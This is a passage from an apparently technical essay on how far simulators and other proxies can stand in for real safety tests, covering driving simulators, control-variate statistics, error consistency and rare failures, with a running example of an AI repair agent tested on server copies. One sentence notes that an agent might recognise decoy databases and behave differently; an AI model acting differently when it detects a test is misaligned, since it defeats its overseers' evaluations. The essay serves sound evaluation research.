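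Recordings from the six unsafe track runs pointed to several causes. In the run with a collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second beforehand. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between giving way and going first. A simulator therefore has to reproduce both what the sensors detect and how the planning software responds over time.

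### The same scenario in two simulators

If simulators represented the world accurately, two of them would produce the same test result for the same scenario. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) compares PreScan with another commercial simulator, Pro-SiVIC, by using both to test PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians but does not brake. The scene was as simple as possible, with one car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right.

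A search algorithm looked for dangerous combinations of the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed. It produced 400 scenarios in each simulator, all of which ended in a collision or near miss. The researchers counted a safety violation when PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. They then replayed each set of scenarios in the other simulator.

| Replay | Violations that recurred | Scenarios without a violation that became violations |
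|---|---|---|
| From PreScan to Pro-SiVIC | 78 of 229 (34.1%) | 38 of 171 (22.2%) |
| From Pro-SiVIC to PreScan | 212 of 236 (89.8%) | 0 of 164 |

PreScan reproduced most of Pro-SiVIC's violations, but Pro-SiVIC reproduced only about a third of PreScan's. In 106 of the 151 violations that disappeared, the car and pedestrian no longer came dangerously close. In the other 45 they did, but PeVi detected the pedestrian. A developer who used only PreScan, which may look like the more cautious choice, would still have missed 38 violations that appeared in Pro-SiVIC.

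The search probably explains part of the disagreement. It selected the most dangerous scenarios it could find in one simulator, which favours scenarios that depend on that simulator's peculiarities. The percentages therefore describe extreme cases and do not show how often the simulators would disagree about ordinary traffic. Ma and Zhao's audits are subject to the same selection effect.

Some measures agreed much better than others. The most consistent was the pedestrian's distance from the warning area, a zone in front of the car that PeVi monitors. It differed by about 1 m or less in 87% to 88% of replays. The car's distance from the pedestrian was also fairly consistent, although it differed by at least 4 m in about 15% of replays from PreScan to Pro-SiVIC.

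Time to collision was the least reliable measure. When the researchers replayed Pro-SiVIC scenarios in PreScan, time to collision differed between the two simulators by more than 3.5 seconds in 49% of cases. PeVi records a value of 4 seconds when the sensor misses the pedestrian or the pedestrian stays far away, so such differences can mean that only one simulator's sensor detected the pedestrian. A safety claim based on time to collision would depend heavily on which simulator the developer used.

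PeVi's failures also seemed to have different causes in the two simulators. In PreScan, most violations occurred when the car was travelling faster than 68 km/h, while in Pro-SiVIC the pedestrian's direction and speed explained most violations. The only consistent finding was that PeVi did badly when the car exceeded 72 km/h. An engineer who diagnosed the problem with only one simulator might therefore fix something that matters little in the other simulator or on the road.

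Borg and colleagues ran no physical tests, so their study cannot show which simulator was closer to reality. They recommend using more than one simulator, which helps only to the extent that the simulators make different errors.

### Tests that are partly simulated

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review of this research, still warns that failures found in simulation may transfer only partially to a physical vehicle. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) collected accounts from practitioners at several companies, who reported that a simulator can be good enough for testing how a car plans its route but unsuitable for testing what its sensors detect. One also pointed out that a network may behave differently once engineers have compressed it to run on a vehicle's own computer. A developer therefore needs evidence that a simulator is accurate for the particular failure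 being tested. Engineering standards, which a later section covers, include similar requirements.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried to find out which parts of a simulation cause the trouble. They again used a small car with a virtual twin, and tested both an end-to-end system and one with separate modules for perception, planning and control. They ran matching scenarios with obstacles in four ways:

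- **Full simulation:** both the car and its sensor data are virtual.
- **Vehicle-in-the-loop:** a physical car drives, but its driving system receives simulated sensor data.
- **Mixed reality:** a physical car drives using its real sensors, and software inserts virtual obstacles into the sensor data.
- **Physical test:** the car, sensors and obstacles are all real.

Full simulation underestimated how much the car's behaviour varies in reality. Using a physical car made its movements more realistic but did not fix the problems with simulated sensor data, which accounted for more of the difference in behaviour than the simulated movements did. Mixed reality came closest to the physical tests and was the best at reproducing real failures. The experiments were run at small scale on two indoor tracks, so they provide limited evidence about cars on public roads. They still support the earlier finding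 that passing a test in simulation does not reliably predict passing it with a physical car, and they extend that finding to a system with separate modules.

Wang and colleagues' comparison of current end-to-end models does not include physical driving, because Bench2Drive is a simulation. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the gap between simulated and physical tests has narrowed for those models.

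The success of mixed reality suggests that developers should simulate only the part of a test that would be dangerous. The software company could run its agent on a live server that also contains decoy databases, and restrict the agent's access so that the decoys are the only data it could destroy. The agent would still face real workloads and delays. The test would miss failures that occur only with customers' own data, and an agent that recognised the decoys might treat them differently.

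## How many broad tests a correlated proxy can save

A developer who cannot justify skipping the broad test may still be able to run it on fewer cases. They run some cases through both the proxy and the broad test, run many more through the proxy alone, and combine the results into one estimate. Statisticians call a proxy used this way a control variate. Unlike Schultzberg's rule, this method needs no record of past changes, because the paired results all come from the system under review.

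### Correcting for an unlucky sample

Suppose the software company wants to know how often its agent fails to finish a repair. It picks 200 jobs at random and has the agent do each one on a live server and on a copy. The agent fails 6% of the jobs on the live servers and 9% on the copies. The company then runs 100,000 other jobs on copies only, and the agent fails 8% of those. The 200 jobs were apparently a little harder than usual, so the agent's overall failure rate on live servers is probably a little below 6%.

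The control-variate estimator makes this correction. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, apply it to robots and driverless cars. In words, it is:

estimate = real average + β × (proxy average on the extra cases − proxy average on the paired cases)

The weight β depends on how strongly the two kinds of result are correlated. With a weight of 0.5, the company's estimate is 6% + 0.5 × (8% − 9%) = 5.5%.

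Write n for the number of paired tests, N for the number of extra simulations, σ² for the variance of a single real result, and ρ for the correlation between the real and simulated results of the same case. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is:

σ²/n × (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n))

This equals σ² × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/(n + N)]. The saving comes from the second term, because the estimate uses all n + N runs to average out the variation that the simulator tracks, but only the n real tests to average out the rest.

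With unlimited simulation, the variance and the number of real tests needed for the same precision both fall to 1 − ρ² of their original values. The next table gives the number of paired tests that would be as precise as 1,000 real tests alone.

| Correlation | Unlimited simulation | 10,000 extra simulations | 1,000 extra simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 910 | 918 | 954 |
| 0.5 | 750 | 768 | 866 |
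| 0.7 | 510 | 535 | 714 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 206 | 436 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 22 | 141 |

The saving depends on the square of the correlation, so a simulator needs a correlation of about 0.71 to halve the number of real tests. Pooled over all 270 trials, the offline and online verdicts on the three Udacity steering networks have a correlation of only 0.24. Used this way, the offline test would have saved about 6% of the online tests.

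The saving also depends on the cost of simulation. If a simulated run costs 1% as much as a real one, the cheapest mix of simulated and real tests costs 28% as much as real tests alone at a correlation of 0.9, and 84% as much at a correlation of 0.5. If a simulated run costs 10% as much as a real one, the saving at a correlation of 0.5 disappears.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a theoretical limit on using language models to judge outputs in place of people. When the judge is only as accurate as the model it grades, corrections of this kind can at most halve the number of human labels needed. Developers of the most capable models may have no judge more accurate than the model they are testing.

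### Why a biased simulator does no harm

If the copied servers made every job look 3 percentage points worse, both proxy averages would rise by 3 points and the difference between them would stay the same. So the estimate is still correct on average even if the simulator is not. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (Chaudhuri and Willcox, 2026) makes the same point about engineering models: a model that takes little compute and has a systematic error can still follow the trends of one that takes much more. Following trends is a much weaker requirement than the accuracy a simulator would need to replace the real tests.

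However, the paired cases must be representative of actual use, and the extra simulations must come from the same range of cases. If the company pairs only jobs on small, tidy servers, the real average describes only those jobs, and no amount of simulation will reveal the problem. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that test data often over-represent interesting or dangerous scenarios, which violates this assumption.

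### Driving tests at intersections

In their main test, Luo and colleagues used recordings of a self-driving car on public roads and a simulator that reconstructs the recorded scenes. They estimated the average distance to the nearest other vehicle using 138 paired runs at intersections and 781 extra simulations. The correlation between real and simulated distances was 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%. Reaching the same precision without simulation would have taken 807 real runs.

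The number of simulations limited the reduction in variance here, since even a perfect simulator would have reduced it by only 781/919, or 85%. The correlation was probably so high partly because each simulation replayed two seconds of the recording and then simulated eight more, so the real and simulated cars started in identical traffic and had little time to diverge. Longer runs, in which steering errors can build up, might correlate less.

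The researchers also used simulations in which other road users follow fixed paths, which take fewer resources to run, to reduce the number of simulations needed in which they react. For displacement error near long vehicles, the correlation between the two was 0.79, and 350 pairs of fixed-path and reactive runs were as informative as 715 reactive runs. The correlation was only about 0.43 for a measure closer to safety, whether the time to collision at intersections fell below one second. At that correlation, the developer would need at most 18% fewer reactive runs, however many fixed-path runs they added.

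#### Training a better proxy

When the correlation is low, a developer can train a small neural network to predict the real result from the simulated one and the features of the case, then use the network's predictions as the proxy. Luo and colleagues tried this with a four-legged robot, for which they had 200 paired tests of how accurately it followed speed commands. The raw correlation was 0.07, so simulation saved no real tests. After they trained the network on 50 of the pairs, the correlation was 0.62, and by the formula 145 pairs would be enough.

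However, the 50 training pairs are also real tests, which brings the total to 195 and almost cancels the saving. The paper says the improvement would otherwise have taken 38% more real tests, but this figure seems to exclude the training pairs, since 200/145 is 1.38. The variances it reports imply only about 6% more. Training is more worthwhile when the data come from other sources. In the driving simulations, networks trained only on other kinds of scenario still improved the correlation, without using up any paired tests.

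### A robot arm and 120 objects

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a virtual model of each from a single photograph. They tested two control programs. One had learned only to pick up a tomato, and the other was π0, a general-purpose robot model fine-tuned on seven objects. Each estimate used 60 paired evaluations and up to 700 or 2,100 extra simulations. A grasp that did not lead to full success received partial credit.

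| Program and test | Correlation | Average real score | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato program | 0.70 | 0.25 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | none |

The variance formula predicts savings of about 45% and 34% in the first two cases. Badithela and colleagues used confidence intervals that are valid for any number of tests, and this stronger guarantee probably accounts for most of the difference.

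The last two rows differ only in whether the tests included a fourth starting position, which was harder for the robot both in reality and in simulation. The simulator apparently distinguished the hard position from the easy ones, but it could not predict which of the remaining attempts would fail. This is a problem for safety testing because a system that is nearly ready for release will have few obvious weaknesses left. But one robot is limited evidence for a general pattern.

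The extra simulations also show how the requirement for representative cases can fail. They used objects from a public collection because no large set of real objects with matching virtual models exists. In the test with four positions, π0's average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the extra ones, so the correction lowers the estimated real score from about 0.83 to 0.78. If the public collection is simply harder, the correction introduces an error that the confidence interval does not account for.

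Other researchers have adopted the method, including for the robot benchmark in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026). But a simulator is not always the best way to save trials. The review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a sequential test that needed about 45% fewer hardware trials because it scored a robot's progress on a task rather than only success or failure. In one comparison, detecting a difference took 80 pass/fail trials but only 18 with a continuous score. For a safety claim, though, a progress score would be another surrogate.

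### Confidence intervals that are too narrow

The formula treats the correlation as known, but developers have to estimate it, often from few pairs. Badithela and colleagues tested the effect of estimating it, using one simulator in place of the real world and, separately, artificial data whose true average they knew. With 100 pairs of artificial data and a loose confidence level, the intervals from Luo and colleagues' method missed the true average more often than that level allows, and adding simulations increased the miss rate.

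The misses occurred in the settings where the method seemed to do best, with narrower intervals than those of Badithela and colleagues. At a confidence level of 99%, the method's intervals were both narrower and valid, but a developer with real data cannot tell whether narrower intervals are valid. Each rate came from only 100 repetitions, so the exact frequency of misses is uncertain.

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains why a closely related estimator can produce intervals that are too narrow. It uses the same pairs to set the weight β and to estimate the remaining uncertainty, so a chance fit to those pairs makes the uncertainty look smaller than it is. On a protein dataset with a correlation of 0.81, intervals based on 20 pairs contained the true average only 87% of the time. Splitting the pairs into two halves solved this. One half is used to set the weight and the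 other to produce the estimate, and then the halves are swapped.

A weak proxy can make the estimate less precise than real tests alone. For normally distributed results and unlimited simulation, Mani and colleagues prove that a proxy helps only if its correlation with the real tests exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of pairs. The threshold is 0.24 with 20 pairs, 0.13 with 60 and 0.07 with 200, and it is higher if the developer splits the pairs. The four-legged robot's raw correlation was almost exactly at the threshold. The reported variance still fell slightly, but the usual variance estimate always falls when a developer adds a proxy, even a useless one.

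Developers who want to stop testing as soon as they have enough evidence need confidence intervals that stay valid however often they check the results. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines such intervals with simulators, but has so far demonstrated this only on synthetic examples.

### The limit for rare failures

A proxy that helps estimate an average may not help estimate other statistics, such as the variance. *Multifidelity Monte Carlo for Efficient Estimation of Drag-Coefficient Statistics* (Boskovic, Pfeiffer and Beck, 2026) supplemented a detailed simulation of satellite drag with two models that need less compute. For the same total compute, adding these models made the typical error in the average drag 1.5 to 3 times smaller in all six test cases. For the variance of the drag, the same models helped in three cases, made little difference in two and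 failed in one, where some of the variance estimates were negative. In that case, the model that needed the least compute tracked the drag well enough but tracked its squared deviations from the average poorly.

Safety claims usually concern the rate of a rare failure. The formula still applies, because that rate is the average of results scored 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. But a proxy scored the same way can correlate strongly with the broad test only if both record failures in mostly the same cases, which is impossible when one records failures much more often than the other.

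Suppose the real system fails in 0.1% of cases and the simulator shows a failure in 1%, including every case that fails in reality. Both fail together in 0.1% of cases, so the covariance is 0.001 − 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00099. The variances are 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 and 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999. The correlation is therefore:

0.00099 / √(0.0099 × 0.000999) ≈ 0.31

The square of the correlation is 0.099, so even unlimited simulation saves at most about a tenth of the real tests, reducing 1,000 to 901. No simulator with these failure rates can do better, because this one already flags every real failure. Giving its results full weight, instead of the weight that minimizes variance, would produce an estimate with about nine times the variance of real tests alone.

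For rare failures, the saving is roughly the share of the simulator's predicted failures that are real, multiplied by the share of real failures that it catches. In the example, this is 10% × 100%, or 10%. A simulator that predicts as many failures but catches only half of the real ones would save 5% × 50%, or 2.5%. A proxy designed to lean towards false alarms suits an inability argument but is therefore a poor control variate.

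The company may be unable to estimate the correlation. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 1,000 real tests have a 37% chance of containing no failures, and at its target rate of 1 in 10,000 they have a 90% chance. If no real test fails, the sample correlation is undefined and the estimated weight is zero, however many failures the simulator shows. The formula then gives a failure rate of zero with no uncertainty, which is wrong. The company has to use the 3/n bound instead, so simulation has not reduced the number of real tests it needs. Control variates therefore save the most tests for claims about average performance and the fewest for claims about rare events, which include most safety claims.

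### Testing the cases that look dangerous

When failures are rare, developers can instead use a simulator to choose where to test. Chaudhuri and Willcox describe importance sampling, in which a fast model finds the region where failures are likely and the slower tests are concentrated there. Developers then have to reweight the results, because the tests no longer represent ordinary use.

In the example, one in ten of the cases the simulator flags is a real failure. If the developer tests 100 flagged cases and finds about 10 failures, the estimated overall rate is 1% × 10% = 0.1%, with a standard error of about 30% of that figure. Random testing would require about 11,000 cases to reach the same precision.

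This saving depends on the simulator flagging every real failure. If it misses some, testing only flagged cases will never reveal them. The developer therefore also has to test cases the simulator doesn't flag, and the simulator can't help choose which ones. To show that these unflagged cases fail at most once in 10,000 times, the developer would need as many tests without a failure as in the broad test it wanted to avoid.

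## Whether failures in the same places have the same cause

The methods in the previous section reduce the need for broad tests only if the proxy and the real system fail on many of the same cases. Such a match does not by itself show that the failures have the same cause. If a simulated car and a physical car leave the road at the same bends, they may do so for different reasons, and an engineer who fixes the problem in simulation may not have fixed it on the road.

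Testers can observe that failures occur in the same places, but any shared cause is an inference. The pedestrian detector that Borg and colleagues tested seemed to fail for different reasons in the two simulators, and Fremont and colleagues found several causes for six unsafe track runs of the same kind of scenario.

### Error consistency

Two systems that rarely fail will agree on most cases even if they have nothing in common. If each passes 90% of cases and their failures are unrelated, both pass 81% and both fail 1%, so they agree 82% of the time by chance. Error consistency, written κ, corrects for this:

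κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two systems agree on a case if both get it right or both get it wrong. For systems with pass rates a and b, chance agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). If the two systems above agreed on 91% of cases instead of the 82% expected by chance, κ would be 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. A κ of 1 means they always fail on the same cases, and a κ of 0 means their failures overlap only as much as expected by chance.

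The formula is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to compare human raters. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied it to image recognition. They compared people with 17 neural networks, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Ten people and the networks sorted the same altered pictures into 16 categories, such as cars and dogs. Some pictures were line drawings or silhouettes, and 1,280 combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. For these combined pictures, the average values were:

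| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and ResNet-50, a standard network | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S had the best score on a benchmark of similarity to the brain, yet its errors were no more like human errors than ResNet-50's were. Networks with very different designs also failed on the same pictures. The highest agreement between two networks' errors, 0.793, was on line drawings, between a network with 121 layers and one with 18.

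Geirhos and colleagues describe consistent errors as a "necessary, but not a sufficient condition" for two systems to work in the same way. Their example is quicksort and mergesort, two sorting algorithms that always produce the same output by different steps. The low κ values are therefore good evidence that people and networks recognise objects differently, but the high values do not establish that the networks work alike. They nevertheless conclude that all the networks seem to use fairly similar strategies, which is plausible because the networks share training data and many building blocks.

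κ can also be low when two systems fail for the same reason, if one fails much more often than the other. The simulator in the previous section that flagged every real failure but also raised nine false alarms for each one would have a κ of only 0.18. It might still fail for the same reason as the real system, but under milder conditions. Like the correlation in the previous section, κ is undefined if neither system fails in any test.

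### Failures that coincide without a shared cause

Suppose the software company has its agent do 10,000 repair jobs, each once on a copy of a server and once on the live server. Of these jobs, 1,000 are on busy servers, which have long logs and heavy traffic. On the copy, the agent reads the whole log and sometimes loses track of its task. On the live server, a filter shows the agent only the latest log entries, so it does not lose track. But the traffic, which the copy lacks, makes some of its commands time out.

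In each setting, the agent fails 60% of the jobs on busy servers and 1% of the others. Among the busy servers, the jobs that fail on the copy are no more likely than the rest to fail live, and the same is true of the other servers. The expected results are:

| Jobs | Fail in both | Fail only on the copy | Fail only live | Pass in both | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy servers (1,000) | 360 | 240 | 240 | 160 | 0 |
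| Other servers (9,000) | 1 | 89 | 89 | 8,821 | 0 |
| All (10,000) | 361 | 329 | 329 | 8,981 | 0.49 |

The agent fails 690 jobs on the copies and 690 on the live servers, and 361 jobs (52% of each group) fail in both settings. If the failures were unrelated, only about 48 would be shared. Observed agreement is 93.4% and chance agreement is 87.2%, so κ is 0.49, which is higher than for two people in the picture experiment. Yet the extra failures have different causes, log length on the copies and traffic on the live servers.

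On busy servers alone, the results match for 520 of the 1,000 jobs, which is exactly what chance would produce (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%). All of the agreement beyond chance in the full table comes from the difference in difficulty between the two groups.

If two systems have the same chance of failing on any given case, but otherwise fail independently, κ has a simple form:

κ = (variance of the failure probability across cases) / (p(1 − p))

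Here p is the overall failure rate. In the example, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.60 − 0.01)² = 0.0313, and p(1 − p) is 0.069 × 0.931 = 0.0642, which again gives 0.49. Differences in difficulty can produce much higher values. If half of the cases were hard, and both systems failed 95% of the hard ones and 5% of the easy ones, κ would be 0.81. So even a κ above the highest one in the picture experiment shows only that some property of the cases affects how often both systems fail, not that it causes their failures in the same way.

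Splitting the cases by difficulty does not show whether the failures share a cause either. Suppose the live server had no filter, long logs caused the failures in both settings, and which of the busy-server jobs failed was random. The table would look the same, including the zeros. To tell a shared cause from two separate ones, the company has to change something and rerun the jobs.

#### Two language models with the same wrong answers

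*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) reports a similar overlap between the errors of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Both models were given questions from financial exams and calculations based on financial tables, along with variants of each question, such as a paraphrase or a new order of options. Both models answered 4,264 items. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 45 of these. Both were wrong on 282, and on 159 of those, each model also gave consistent answers across the variants.

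The paper reports that 159 is 3.5 times the expected number and reasonably rejects independence. It then suggests that the mechanism behind these errors is not specific to finance, but that does not follow. In the company's example, shared failures are 7.6 times the number expected by chance, although the mechanisms are unrelated. Difficulty is an obvious alternative explanation here too, because the rate of consistent wrong answers rose from 3.8% on the first level of an analysts' exam to 5.2% on the second, which requires more calculation. Mistakes in the answer key would also make two good models appear to fail together.

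The paper's practical warning does not depend on the cause. Across all the data, 60% of wrong answers were ones the model gave consistently. A developer who used consistency as a proxy for correctness would therefore accept most of the errors, and asking a second model would not reveal the errors both models make.

### Using two simulators to predict a third

Agreement on where failures occur can help predict failures even if nobody knows their cause. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) tested whether two general-purpose driving simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, could together predict failures in a third simulator better than either could alone. The third simulator models the one-sixteenth-scale car from the experiments by Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella described earlier.

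The researchers used three steering networks, each in two versions, one trained on ordinary simulator images and the other on images altered to look real. They generated about 10,000 road tests and grouped the roads by number of turns and sharpest curve. For each group, they multiplied the failure rates from the two simulators, so a group counted as dangerous only if the car failed in both. The table shows how closely the failure rates for these groups correlated with those for the model of the small car.

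| Network and images | BeamNG | Udacity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2, simulated | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.710 |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 0.733 | 0.588 | 0.700 |
| Epoch, simulated | 0.561 | 0.428 | 0.571 |
| Dave-2, realistic | 0.391 | 0.377 | 0.457 |
| Chauffeur, realistic | 0.417 | 0.337 | 0.422 |
| Epoch, realistic | 0.469 | 0.521 | 0.450 |

The combination beat both simulators in four of the six cases. On average, its correlation was only 0.006 higher than the better simulator's, but 0.09 higher than the worse one's. Combining the simulators therefore mainly protects developers from choosing the worse one, which matters because they usually can't tell in advance which is better.

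These correlations compare groups of roads, and a sharp bend is likely to be hard for any network in any simulator. The correlations could therefore arise entirely from differences in difficulty, like the κ of 0.49 in the company's example. They are still just as useful for predicting which roads are dangerous for the small car, but they are not evidence that the car leaves the road for the same reason in each simulator.

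Because the combination rule ignores failures that occur in only one simulator, it reduces false alarms, which helps a team with little time for physical tests. A developer who wants to skip tests should count those failures and skip only the roads where the car drives safely in both simulators.

### Searching for failures in several simulators at once

In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) used a program that searches for failures by running each candidate road in two simulators and favouring roads where the car leaves its lane in both. They then replayed a selection of the failures five times in a third simulator and counted a failure as valid only if it recurred every time.

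On average, 70% of the failures were valid. The rate was 65% when the researchers searched in two simulators separately and merged the results, as Biagiola and colleagues had done, and 47% when they searched in only one. But to count as valid, a failure from a single simulator had to recur in both of the others, while a failure from the paired search had to recur in only one more. If 67% of single-simulator failures recurred in a second simulator, and 70% of those recurred in the third, 47% would pass both checks. The additional check could therefore explain much of the gap between 47% and 70%.

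How well a pair of simulators worked also depended on the driving system. Of the failures found with BeamNG and Donkey, a simulator for small cars, 99% were valid for a convolutional network and 98% for a transformer. For a third system, which also uses a planned path, only about 25% were valid. A developer who had checked this pair on the first two systems would have had good reason to trust it on the third, where about three-quarters of the failures it found were invalid. The best pair for that system was BeamNG and Udacity, and 80% of the failures they found were valid.

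Sorokin and colleagues suggest that BeamNG and Donkey might expose faults in control because they model a car's movement differently, while BeamNG and Udacity might expose faults in perception because they draw the scene differently. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it. They consider the root causes of disagreements between simulators outside the scope of their study.

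They also assume that a failure in all three simulators "indicates a true defect" in the driving system. Requiring all three to agree is a reasonable way to exclude the quirks of a single simulator, but it cannot exclude failures caused by something the simulators share. All three used roads from the same generator and had matched scenery. If the generator produced a bend that no engineer would build, the car might leave its lane in every simulator but never on a real road.

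### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

People outside an AI company usually cannot examine the internal workings of its models, so they often study open models and hope that the findings carry over. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how far they do, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They distinguish three kinds of agreement:

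- **Observational:** the two models give similar answers with similar confidence.
- **Causal:** when researchers delete a sentence from the prompt, the two models' answers shift in the same direction and by similar amounts. This shift is the sentence's attribution.
- **Structural:** the models are similar internally, for example in how much attention they give to each part of the prompt. Researchers can check this only for open models.

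The researchers calculated r², the share of the variation in one model that another explains. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the median r² across pairs of models was 0.718 for predictions, 0.451 for attributions and 0.904 for attention. But attention in one model explained almost none of the variation in another's attributions (0.002). Two models can therefore attend to the same sentences and still base their answers on different ones.

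Deleting a sentence produced an internal response of similar size across open models, with a median r² of 0.843. The direction of the response, meaning how far it pointed towards "yes" or "no", was much less similar, with a median r² of 0.201. A researcher who measured only the size would have concluded that the models processed the sentence in much the same way.

Part of the agreement on predictions has the same cause as the agreement in the company's table. The models usually answer correctly, so their scores form two clusters, one for questions whose answer is yes and one for questions whose answer is no. The median r² for predictions falls to 0.498 within the "yes" questions and 0.407 within the "no" questions. The medians for attributions are 0.428 and 0.429, about the same as before. Most of the gap between predictions and attributions therefore disappears when the two groups are analyzed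 separately.

On questions that both models answer correctly, the order reverses, with an r² of about 0.2 for predictions and more than 0.5 for attributions. This reversal is weaker evidence than the other results because selecting only correct answers narrows the range of scores, which by itself can lower the r² for predictions. Even so, the results better support the conclusion that neither matching predictions nor matching internal measurements guarantees matching attributions than the simpler claim that models agree on answers but not on reasons.

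An open model can still be a useful stand-in under conditions that researchers have checked. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. Qwen was right 82% of the time in the third of prompts where one sentence supported the answer most strongly, and 47% of the time in the rest. Random guessing would be right 29% of the time on the first group, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would be right 63% of the time.

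These results come from tasks with a fixed set of answers and from models that are no longer the most capable. The study left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because they do not give users the probabilities that the method needs. The results may therefore be a poor guide to how well today's open models can be used to explain the longer, free-form work of today's closed ones. Auditors should mainly check for the kind of agreement their claim requires. If deleting a misleading sentence makes an open model behave safely, the auditor should delete the same sentence from the closed model's prompt before claiming that the deletion would also help the closed model.

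### How to test for a shared cause

The most direct test is to remove the suspected cause in both settings and see whether both kinds of failure stop. The company could take the 360 busy-server jobs that failed in both settings and run them again with shorter logs. It also needs to rerun them unchanged, because if chance plays a part in each run, 40% of the jobs will pass the second time without any fix.

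The expected results, under the causes assumed in the example, are:

| Second run of 360 jobs | Failures on the copy | Failures on the live server |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 216 | 216 |
| Shorter logs | 4 | 216 |
| Less traffic | 216 | 4 |

Shorter logs stop nearly all the extra failures on the copy and none of those on the live server. If long logs had caused both, the live server would also have had about 4 failures. Without the unchanged run, the company would see live failures fall from 360 to 216 and might believe shorter logs had prevented 40% of them.

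Removing a suspected cause can stop a failure even if it wasn't the real cause. Shortening a log, for example, also gives the agent less to read, which could make the job easier for unrelated reasons, or take away information that the agent needs. Chlenski and colleagues warn that deletions can have such side effects because they produce unusual inputs. The company could check for this by removing the same amount of text from another part of the agent's instructions. A removal can also fail to reveal a real cause. If a server has two problems and either is enough to make the agent fail, removing only one won't stop the failure.

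#### Changing the strength of the cause

If long logs cause the failures in both settings, both failure rates should rise as the company makes the logs longer, though they may start rising at different lengths. If only the failure rate on the copy rises, log length cannot explain the failures on the live server over the range tested.

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on image networks in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*. Supervised networks learn from labelled pictures, while self-supervised networks learn mostly from unlabelled ones. A supervised and a self-supervised network made errors on the same pictures about as consistently as two networks of the same kind did, which the researchers took as evidence of similar processing. They also applied 12 kinds of distortion to the pictures, most at increasing strength.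 Most self-supervised networks lost accuracy in much the same way as supervised ones, but a group called SimCLR coped much better with some kinds of noise and with low contrast, a difference that the overall similarity in errors had not revealed.

#### Predicting new failures and testing rival explanations

Many explanations may fit the same past failures, so a stronger test is to predict failures on new cases before running them, ideally cases where rival explanations lead to different predictions. Busy servers usually have both long logs and heavy traffic, so the company cannot tell from ordinary jobs which one causes the failures. It could look for quiet servers with long logs and busy servers with short ones. If log length is the shared cause, the agent should often fail on the quiet servers, both on the copy and live. If traffic causes the live failures, the live agent should do well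 on the quiet servers and badly on the busy ones.

The same logic applies to pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, shape and texture both indicate a cat, so a correct answer does not show which one the network used. If a picture has a cat's shape and an elephant's texture, the network's choice between "cat" and "elephant" shows which it relied on. Geirhos and colleagues found that most self-supervised networks preferred texture, as supervised ones usually do, while people strongly preferred shape. This is better evidence of a shared weakness than the overlap in the networks' errors, because it tests a particular explanation. It is still incomplete, since two networks could both rely on texture but process it differently.

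Researchers could test Sorokin and colleagues' explanation for their simulator pairs in the same way. To check whether differences in how simulators model movement expose control faults, they could add a control fault to one driving system and a perception fault to another, then predict which pair of simulators would find each fault more reliably.

### When the cause matters

For some purposes, the company does not need to know why the agent fails. Here the agent fails equally often in both settings, so κ equals the correlation between the results. The formula in the previous section implies that a correlation of 0.49 could save up to 24% of the live tests needed to estimate the overall failure rate. The company can also use the copies to decide where to look for live failures. A job that fails on the copy has a 52% chance of failing live, compared with 3.5% for a job that passes. Both uses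 work even though the causes differ, as long as the company keeps the same agent and the same mix of servers.

A repair can undo this. Suppose the company changes how the agent reads logs, and its failure rate on copies of busy servers falls from 60% to 1%. Overall, failures on copies fall from 6.9% to 1%. The rate on live servers is still 6.9%, so the company would be wrong to report that it has removed most of the agent's failures. And since the agent now fails at the same 1% rate on all copies, κ falls to zero and the copies no longer help to predict live failures.

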